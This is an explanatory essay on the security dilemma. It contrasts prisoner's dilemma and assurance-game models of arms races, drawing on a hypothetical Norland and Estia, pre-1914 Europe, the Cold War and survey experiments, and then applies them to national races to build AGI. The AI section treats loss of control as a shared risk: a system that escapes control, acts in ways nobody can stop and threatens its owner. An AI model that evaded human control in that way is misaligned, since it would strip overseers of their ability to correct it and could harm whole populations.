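*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) is more pessimistic about talk. In its model, two states are unsure how far military technology favours the attacker, which affects them both. If it favours attack, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise an assurance game. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. A state whose reading barely favours defence has to worry that the other's reading favours attack and that the other will therefore arm, so it arms too. A state whose reading favours defence slightly more has to worry that it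 faces a state like the first, so it also arms, and the same reasoning repeats without end. Restraint becomes impossible even when each state is certain that the other is trustworthy and certain that the other has no doubts about it either.

When readings are as likely to be too high as too low, this unravelling happens if the trust threshold is above one half. It would therefore happen to Norland and Estia at S = −5 but not in the original Matrix B. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk by one side alone cannot help in their model, and find conditions under which talk by both sides also fails. They offer the endless chain of doubts as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions of one another, not as a literal description.

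Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk does not help states in a prisoner's dilemma. It also does not solve the problem when the underlying cause is a faulty warning system.

### Attack, defence and four worlds

Two variables from Jervis explain much of why the trust threshold is high in one period and low in another. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an army and take territory or to hold one's own. This mainly affects the payoffs, since being caught unarmed is worse when conquest is easy. The second is distinguishability, or how easily a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones, which affects what it can learn from its neighbour's purchases.

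Jervis splits the advantage of attack into two parts. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose Norland adds 10 drones, and each side needs only half as many as the other has added to feel as safe as before. Estia adds 5, Norland 2.5, Estia 1.25, and the race dies out after about 20 drones in total. If each side instead needs 20% more than the other has added, the additions run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. The second part is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that already exist. This second part matters less for arms races than for whether a crisis turns into a war.

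Combining the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | 2. A security dilemma, but a manageable one. Example: most periods of history |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that the other side can find | 4. Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that the other side cannot find |

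In the first world, security seekers buy the same weapons as expansionist states and have the same reason to strike first. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected the next one to be similar. States sharply raised their military budgets in response to one another, and both sides thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation.

In the second world, a state's arms still alarm its neighbours, but they increase its own safety more than they reduce anyone else's. Fortifications have usually made attack harder than defence, while armies and mobile guns could be used for either. A state in this world can safely react slowly, and can show restraint by keeping fewer arms than its rival.

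Jervis found no historical case of the third world and described a hypothetical one from the nuclear age. Neither superpower could defend its cities, so each relied on being able to retaliate, and a weapon that threatened the other's ability to retaliate was offensive even if its owner wanted it for protection. Missiles on submarines were good for retaliation but not for destroying other submarines, which took separate weapons. A state that wanted only to deter could therefore show this by not buying anti-submarine weapons. If such weapons worked well, attack would have the advantage, and each side would have to watch closely for signs that the other was acquiring them. If they worked badly, the two states would be in the fourth world, where each could build as many missile submarines as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

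Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, even when those beliefs are wrong. According to Jervis, if European leaders in the first decade of the twentieth century had understood the available technology, Europe would have been in his fourth world, where defence has the advantage and can be distinguished from offence. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Germany and France could both have made their frontiers very strong. After 1918, leaders expected defence to dominate again. That helped Britain and France to arm less and stay calm, but Germany looked for a way to break the stalemate and found one in 1940.

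### Can anyone tell attack from defence?

Many people have doubted that offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have turned the attack into a disaster for Germany. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

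A security seeker may also have good reasons to want weapons suited to attack. It may need to recover lost ground, force an enemy to make peace, or keep a promise to help an ally. After the First World War, France had promised to help its partners in Eastern Europe and could protect them only by invading Germany. Expansionist states also want defences. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their policies.

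Jervis accepts all these cases. He replies with an argument from Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, that practical people can recognise clearly offensive and clearly defensive weapons even without a sharp line between the two. Fortresses and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Most delegations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. Jervis also suggests asking which side would need a weapon if the other did not have it. Germany needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had none, but France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none.

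The reply is stronger than it may look, because an observer does not need a perfect distinction to learn something. Suppose that 80% of expansionist states would choose long-range drones and 20% short-range ones, and that security seekers would do the reverse. Estia, starting from a 10% suspicion of Norland, should raise it to 31% on seeing long-range drones and lower it to 3% on seeing short-range ones. A fifth of each group behaves misleadingly, and the choice is still informative. It stops being informative only when both kinds of state would make it equally often, which is the difficulty with Germany's western forts. (Treaties that favour defensive weapons face the same problem of classification.)

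The test fails for some forces. Jervis concedes that navies and tactical air forces are hard to classify, and that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. That fits poorly with his claim that Europe was in the fourth world just before 1914. He argues convincingly that its leaders misjudged the power of defence, but less convincingly that they could have recognised a peaceful neighbour by its weapons.

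## How can an observer tell which failure is driving a race?

Matrix A and Matrix B can both end with Norland and Estia armed and getting 1 each. When they do, an observer cannot tell which game the countries are playing by counting drones. Watching the race unfold does not help much either, because in both games the best response to an arming rival is to arm.

The purpose of a weapon can be just as ambiguous. George W. Bush's administration defended its plans for a missile shield as protection against a limited attack by a state such as Iran or North Korea. Booth and Wheeler report that critics abroad thought the United States might one day combine the shield with its nuclear missiles in a disarming strike.

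Even expansion is uncertain evidence of a state's motives because, as Jervis points out, a state content with what it has may seize land or resources to protect it. Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly because it feared losing supplies in wartime. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect "the gateways of India", and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

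### The test

A state's best choice differs between the two matrices only when the other state restrains. So an observer needs to ask whether the state would still arm if it were certain that the other would not. It would in Matrix A, where T > R, but not in Matrix B, where R > T.

"Certain" has to include how the other state would respond. Jervis notes that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed in much the same way as a stag hunt, and a calculation shows why. Suppose Norland and Estia play Matrix A every year with δ = 0.8, and each always sees what the other did. Each chooses between the grim trigger, which restrains until the other arms, and arming every year. The total values are:

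| | Estia uses the grim trigger | Estia always arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland uses the grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Norland always arms** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game. An Estian minister who expects Norland to respond to arming could therefore say truthfully that Estia would not arm if Norland held back, even though Estia would prefer to be the only one with drones. If Norland could never detect the drones, arming would be worth 25 to Estia and restraint only 15. An observer has to ask what Estia would do if Norland would stay unarmed whatever Estia did.

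Few states in an arms race ever face that situation, so an observer needs indirect evidence. Private papers in which officials compare the outcomes are probably the best kind, though they can leave out the comparison that matters. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered three possibilities:

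- If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost.
- If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage.
- If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, but much better off than if only Russia had built.

Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The memorandum shows that Britain preferred building to being left behind (P > S), but this is true in both games. The memorandum does not show whether Britain would have preferred a railway of its own to no railways at all.

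A state that would arm even if its rival showed restraint is not necessarily expansionist. Jervis notes that the prisoner's dilemma has defensive as well as offensive incentives to defect. The state might also be arming against a third country, or because its arms industry has influence over the government. Of these states, only an expansionist one would use the weapons to take something.

### Which game was the nuclear race?

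Scholars have argued about the right model for decades. In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder compared several games as models of international crises and the security dilemma. Jervis later used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to study what makes cooperation more likely in each.

According to Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, the economist Thomas Schelling modelled the nuclear rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. He began by assuming that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to coexist peacefully. But he considered the prisoner's dilemma more accurate than an assurance game because the stakes were so high and each side was so unsure of the other's intentions. Amadae objects that this choice made it seem normal for a security seeker to want dominance even over a cooperative rival.

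The objection is sound. Uncertainty about Estia lowers Norland's trust, *p*, but it does not raise T above R. A Norland with the payoffs of Matrix B and S = −5 will arm if its trust in Estia is only 60%, but it would still prefer that neither side armed. It would keep an agreement if it trusted Estia to do the same, while a Norland with the payoffs of Matrix A would look for ways to cheat. A model that treats both cases as a prisoner's dilemma correctly predicts that Norland will arm, but wrongly predicts what could stop it.

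Amadae thinks the choice of model also affected policy. By the late 1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so each could destroy the other in retaliation. In Amadae's view, this and the first strategic arms limitation agreement removed any prisoner's dilemma. American hardliners nevertheless kept pressing for the ability to prevail at every level of conflict. In 1980 President Carter, who had come to office hoping to reduce nuclear arms, signed a directive that prepared the country to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war. Amadae argues that standard game theory favours this policy over mutual deterrence, but attributes Carter's change of mind to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, an earlier defence secretary. It is therefore hard to say how much game theory contributed.

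The social psychologist Morton Deutsch defends the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the hydrogen bomb race. American leaders believed that if the Soviets developed the bomb first, they would test it and try to exploit the advantage. Deutsch thinks this belief was probably correct. In his account, both governments were tempted to make themselves safer by getting ahead and were afraid of falling behind. If he is right, the race had the payoffs of Matrix A even though both sides wanted security.

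Hindsight has not settled the question. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis admits that he has given different answers over the years about whether each side's search for security drove the Cold War. He also wonders whether his support for the Democrats influenced his early views on foreign policy.

### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous tried to answer this question by surveying politicians. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) used survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both sides' public declarations. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993) added surveys of members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted.

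Plous concluded that the nuclear race had come to resemble a *perceptual dilemma*. In this situation each side likes mutual arms reductions best and wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, but believes that the other side would most like to be the only one armed. If Norland were in a perceptual dilemma, its view of the four outcomes might look like this:

| Outcome | Value to Norland | Value to Estia, as Norland imagines it |
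|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 5 | 3 |
| Only Norland arms | 3 | 0 |
| Only Estia arms | 0 | 5 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |

Norland has the payoffs of Matrix B but thinks Estia has those of Matrix A, and Estia makes the same mistake about Norland. An observer could detect this double signalling failure by comparing what each government wants with what the other thinks it wants.

The method uses the right question, but the answers need careful interpretation. A politician has good reason to tell a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best. Suppose 95% of officials in security-seeking states would say so, and 80% in expansionist ones. An observer who thought a state was 50% likely to be expansionist should lower that estimate only to 46% after hearing this answer. The Soviet respondents were substitutes for the real decision-makers. The Australians and Israelis had less reason to flatter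 either superpower, but could only report their impressions of foreign leaders.

Plous writes that Soviet and American preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, so he does not claim that all of it was a misunderstanding. A race can thus begin because both sides want an advantage and continue after they have stopped wanting one, since neither side knows that the other has changed. An observer's correct diagnosis of such a race could therefore be out of date two decades later.

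### Seeing the rival's point of view

To apply the test, officials often have to imagine how the world looks to the rival. Many international relations scholars have recommended this as a cure for misperception. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that doing so also carries risks.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States in which members of each public considered a rivalry with the other country. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. In this kind of thinking, people regard their own side's actions as defensive and overlook how the other side sees them.

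Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. The effect also depended on what people already believed about the adversary, which is consistent with the two matrices. If an Estian voter believes that Norland is expansionist, trying to think like a Norlander means imagining an expansionist more vividly.

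Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves surveyed 6,292 people about cooperation with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. Prompts to consider the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reanalyses survey data from China and the United States and reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation.

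Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested whether people who make the effort to understand others' fears get them right. The study involved 839 people in the United States and used climate change and illegal immigration instead of a foreign rival. Half the participants rated how much one of these issues threatened them, on nine kinds of harm such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people who were worried, and compared the results with random guessing.

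Participants who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were right less often than random guesses would have been, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth. Sharing a party or an ideology with the worried group mattered less than sharing the worry. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help.

If this carries over to foreign policy, Norland's ministers would find it hard to work out why Estia is afraid of Norland, because they are among the people least likely to find Norland frightening. Their task would probably be harder than the participants' was, since the experiment involved no enemy, secrecy or deception.

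Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that might calm their fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But reminding someone that defensive weapons exist is a much weaker reassurance than showing them a rival that has bought only defensive weapons. The result suggests that people are hard to talk out of their fears, but it is little evidence for or against Jervis's view that the weapons themselves can ease them.

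Governments may not judge this better than the public does. Kertzer analysed 162 paired experimental treatments and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and ordinary citizens make decisions. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American officials during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. A minister in a hurry is therefore more likely to mistake a frightened rival for an aggressor than to mistake an aggressor for a frightened rival.

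### What each mistake costs

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls an expansionist state "greedy". The standard advice for dealing with such a state is to deter it by building up military advantages, making resolve clear and trying to weaken it. Glaser warns that the security dilemma rules out an equally simple way to deal with an insecure state.

Suppose Norland has the payoffs of Matrix B with S = −5, and Estia sees what Norland does before choosing. A security-seeking Estia copies Norland, and an expansionist Estia arms regardless. Norland's payoffs are then:

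| | Estia is a security seeker | Estia is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland restrains** | 5 | −5 |
| **Norland arms** | 1 | 1 |

Reassuring an expansionist Estia costs Norland 6, because it gets −5 when it could have had 1. Threatening a frightened Estia costs it 4, because it gets 1 when it could have had 5. Norland should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that Estia is expansionist is no more than 40%. (When both states had to choose at the same time, the limit was 25%, because Norland could hope to be the only one armed.)

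Britain risked these two errors in the mid-1930s, when it did not yet know what the new Nazi government wanted. As Booth and Wheeler describe the choice, confronting Germany might inflame a nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already provoked, while accepting German rearmament might give Germany a head start in an arms race.

The mistakes also differ in how easily a government can discover them. Norland soon finds out if it has trusted an expansionist Estia, perhaps disastrously. But if it threatens a frightened Estia, Estia arms just as an expansionist would, so Norland doesn't discover its mistake and may think it judged Estia correctly. The harm from this second mistake is smaller in any one year but can recur for decades.

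This makes a brief experiment with restraint more valuable than it appears from the table. Suppose Norland holds back for one year and returns to arming if Estia exploits this. At δ = 0.8, gaining 4 every year is worth 20, against a single loss of 6, so the experiment is worthwhile even if Norland thinks there is a 77% chance that Estia is expansionist. Plous likewise suggested that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma. But the calculation assumes that Norland can recover from a bad year and that an expansionist Estia would exploit its restraint immediately. Estia might do better to hold back until Norland had dismantled its factories.

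Threats can backfire even if the other government is not frightened. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a 2015 survey experiment in China to test how leaders could make concessions in a territorial dispute without losing public support. Approval was higher when leaders cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation, than when they simply conceded. It was lower when they backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. A threat may thus make it harder for the other government to comply.

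### Both failures at once

A government that does not know what its rival wants has to guard against both cheating and fear, so it may seem to matter little in practice which failure is driving the race.

Inspection can partly make up for not knowing a rival's payoffs. Suppose Norland needs 75% trust to restrain itself and thinks there is a 30% chance that Estia has the payoffs of Matrix A. Its trust is at most 70%, so it arms. If the two states then sign a treaty with inspections that would catch a cheat with at least 25% probability each year, even an expansionist Estia does better by complying at δ = 0.8. Norland can expect either kind of Estia to comply, so it no longer has to know which one it faces.

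Diagnosis still matters for Norland's other decisions. Norland might keep a drone factory on standby to make its threat of a response believable. This would discourage an expansionist Estia from cheating, but it might convince a security-seeking Estia that Norland was planning to break the treaty. If Estia is security-seeking, Norland would do better to make the factory less threatening, even if that slowed its response.

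A state may also have no single set of aims. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, observes that states contain both aggressive and defensive elites. It also expresses doubt that China and the United States actually have defensive intentions. If an Estian defence minister wants Norland's territory and an Estian prime minister wants to be left alone, the country's payoffs depend on which of them prevails, and this may change with the next election.

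### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Offensive realists, who hold that states without a higher authority above them must compete for power, think it is nearly useless to ask which failure is driving a race. Booth and Wheeler describe this as a fatalist view, in which the sensible policy is to distrust every other state and take any advantage that prudence allows. They quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". On this view, a state that seeks security will behave much like an expansionist one, and a rival that seems peaceful now may not be later.

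A government's uncertainty about another's intentions, which Booth and Wheeler accept is unavoidable, does not by itself justify assuming the worst. With S = −5, Norland needs 75% trust, not 100%. If being caught unarmed would mean destruction, say S = −100, the threshold rises to 98%, and Posen's rule becomes a reasonable approximation. The rule is therefore better suited to a state that could not survive a mistake than to one that could. It also leaves out the losses from needless arming, which both states bear if both follow it.

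In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, reassurance helped less than their model predicted, and how well it worked depended on how much trust there was beforehand. This gives offensive realists some support, but it does not show that reassurance cannot work.

The argument about the future is harder to answer. Suppose Norland knows that Estia is peaceful now, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that it will turn expansionist for good. The chance that Estia will still be peaceful in ten years is 74%, just below the 75% that Norland needs. If Norland's drones would take ten years to build, it has a reason to start today, even though it fully trusts Estia now. If it could build them within a year of seeing Estia change, it would have to worry only about the 3% chance of a change in the coming year.

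## Which failure describes competition over AI?

Companies in several countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do. Some also aim for *superintelligence*, which would far outperform people at nearly all of that work. Suppose Norland and Estia are each deciding whether to race to build such a system. As with drones, the question is whether Norland would still race if it were certain that Estia would not.

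The answer depends on the danger that Norland might lose control of the AI system it builds, which hardly arises with drones. The system might then act in ways that nobody intended or could stop. If it were powerful enough, it could ruin both countries, including one that had held back. Models of AI competition reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about this shared danger.

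### The prize and the shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that simultaneously choose either a *baseline* strategy or an *accelerated* one, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country always builds AGI in this model, so restraint means developing it carefully rather than not developing it.

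The country that gets there first receives a payoff *W*, and the other *L*. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

By accelerating against a careful rival, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is worth more than the shared cost:

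**(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) > *c***

If the gain from racing is less than *c*, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose *W* is 10, *L* is 2 and *x* is 25%. The gain is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, and the payoffs depend on *c* as follows.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| T: races alone | 7 | 4 |
| R: both careful | 6 | 6 |
| P: both race | 5 | 2 |
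| S: careful alone | 3 | 0 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The report's title describes only one of the two cases in its model. In the other case, the trust a country needs before it holds back equals the gain from racing divided by the shared cost, *c*. With a gain of 2 and a shared cost of 4, that is 2/4, or 50%. A small rise in the danger that brings the shared cost just above 2 can make restraint possible but still unlikely, because the country would need almost complete trust.

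Abraham and colleagues assume the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do, even if the careful country wins. Therefore, if one country races, the other cannot make anyone safer by holding back. They also assume both countries agree on how large the danger is. They acknowledge that changing either assumption could change the game.

### When AGI may be years away

In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, both collect *interim returns* from gradual progress, such as income from better products.

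These returns can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the shared cost is 4 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so the countries can expect nine years of interim returns first. A country that races alone until the end gets 4 instead of 6 on the final outcome, a loss of 2. But if racing also earns it an extra 0.25 a year, it gains 2.25 over the nine years, which is more than it loses.

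Repetition also makes punishment possible. Suppose the shared cost is again 1, so that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country will race permanently once it discovers that the other has raced. Ignoring interim returns, a country that cheats gains 2 only if AGI arrives before the discovery, but bears the shared cost of 1 in any case. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, cheating brings a net loss even if discovery takes six years, since AGI has a 47% chance of arriving in that time and the expected gain is 0.94. If the chance is 30% a year, cheating brings a net gain once discovery takes two years.

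An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore fail when AGI seems close. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of model, in which verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root treats sabotage as the bad outcome, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the threat of it as a way to deter bids for AI dominance. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, each of which makes the competition worse.

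Surprisingly, repetition makes things worse, although it can sustain restraint in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. One possible reason is that the threat of punishment deters a country only if it expects to remain vulnerable, and a wonder weapon could make it invulnerable. Root's last extension adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, and cooperation then becomes possible under some conditions. This matches the effect of raising *c*.

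### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating because it creates three dangers.

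Racing could lead to war. A system that could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. A racing state could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A rival that could steal the research would erase the leader's advantage, while one that could not would have more reason to attack.

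Another danger is that a system able to defeat any army could escape control and threaten its owner. Such a large military advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw resources away from that work. The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might end American democracy.

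These dangers make the game an assurance game by lowering T, since they threaten even a state that races alone and wins. The premise about survival does not make it one, because even a security seeker may prefer a monopoly to mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with this matrix:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

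The payoff matrix describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is listed first. A player then does better by cooperating if the rival cooperates (10 rather than 2) and by defecting if the rival defects (1 rather than 0). The usual convention lists the row player's payoff first. Read that way, a player does better by cooperating whether the rival cooperates (10 rather than 0) or defects (2 rather than 1), so neither needs to trust the other. The order is probably a slip and does not affect the argument.

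The size of the payoffs matters more. On the corrected reading, a state cooperates once its trust reaches 1/9, or about 11%. That fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But they also write that a state focused on survival regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, whereas in the matrix a lone cooperator's payoff is only 1 lower than under mutual defection. If that payoff were −50, the required trust would be 86%.

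In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it expects a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it had more than 90% trust that China would not build. If building also carried a separate 20% risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would rise to 28%, and the United States would hold back with anything over 72% trust. The case for relaxed verification therefore depends on racing being very dangerous.

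### From Matrix A to Matrix B

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, focuses on the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Norland and Estia could face the same risk. Suppose their payoffs are those of Matrix A as long as any system they build stays under control, but both countries get −15 if the builder loses control. If neither builds, there is no risk.

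At a 20% chance of losing control, a state that builds alone gets 5 with 80% probability and −15 with 20% probability, for an average of 1. The table shows all four payoffs at different levels of risk.

| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Type of game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 5% | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
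| 11% | 2.8 | 3 | −0.76 | −1.65 | Assurance game | 82% |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | −1.4 | −2.25 | Assurance game | 46% |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | −2.2 | −3 | Assurance game | 29% |

The game changes when the risk reaches 10%, where building alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. Above that, the payoffs have the order of Matrix B, although neither state has become friendlier. At a risk of 20%, Estia prefers that nobody builds, even if it would love to dominate Norland. Expansionist states can therefore be in an assurance game over superintelligence, even if they would be in a prisoner's dilemma over drones.

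The LessWrong essay derives a general rule for this crossing point. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the game changes when the risk of losing control reaches 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear AGI see building it and using it as the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. The essay answers that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. This is correct, because a state deciding whether to cheat on a compliant rival compares only winning, doom and mutual restraint.

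But the cost of losing affects how much trust a state needs. Suppose that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that the risk of losing control is 20%. Using the essay's payoffs, a state needs 44% trust if losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, and 62% if losing is three times as bad. Ash's fear is a good reason to want strong assurance that a rival has stopped, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

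The result also depends on whose payoffs count. A reader of the essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. According to an essay in Time, most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might. If such people decide whether to race, they may face a prisoner's dilemma while their country as a whole would prefer that nobody raced.

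### If the rival will build anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy AGI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper assumes that a firm that comes second faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does. Waiting then gives the firm no protection, while racing gives it some chance of controlling the outcome.

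The same thing happens to Norland in the example at a 20% risk. If Estia is building, Norland gets −2.2 by building too and −3 by holding back. But if Estia stopped, Norland would get more by holding back than by building. The argument explains why a race can continue when everyone expects it to end badly, and it is compatible with the race being an assurance game.

The calculation changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose a single builder has a 15% chance of losing control, but the haste of a two-way race raises this to 30%. If Estia is building, Norland now gets −2.25 by holding back and −3.8 by joining in. Since Norland also prefers restraint when Estia restrains, it has no reason to build whatever Estia does. If a race is dangerous enough, the two governments can stop it without trusting each other, provided that both recognise the danger.

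### Leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, includes all these possibilities in one model. Two states choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both states. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

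The results depend on how bad a catastrophe would be (in multiples of the benefit of winning safely), how much of the prize goes to the winner, how far ahead one state is, and how uncertain the technology is. When the technology is more uncertain, a lead or a burst of speed has less effect on who wins. The next table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two equally capable states.

**How bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely**

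| | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A different problem appears when one state is far ahead. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states played by the same rules. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Building trust would not help, because the leader already pauses and the laggard exploits that.

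The model fits careful development better than a ban, because in it one of the states still wins even if both pause. The 15% figure is also open to doubt. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, who estimated the total risk from advanced AI, but a state's choice depends on how much racing adds to that risk. If careful development had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and racing had a 15% chance, a state could remove only a third of the danger by pausing.

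Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now but perceptions are moving in its favour. They cite open letters by researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a 2023 declaration of concern signed by 28 countries. These show that many people are worried, but they are weak evidence of how governments would behave. A government gives up little by signing a declaration, and the government actions on their list all date from 2023 and 2024.

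### Drones and targeting

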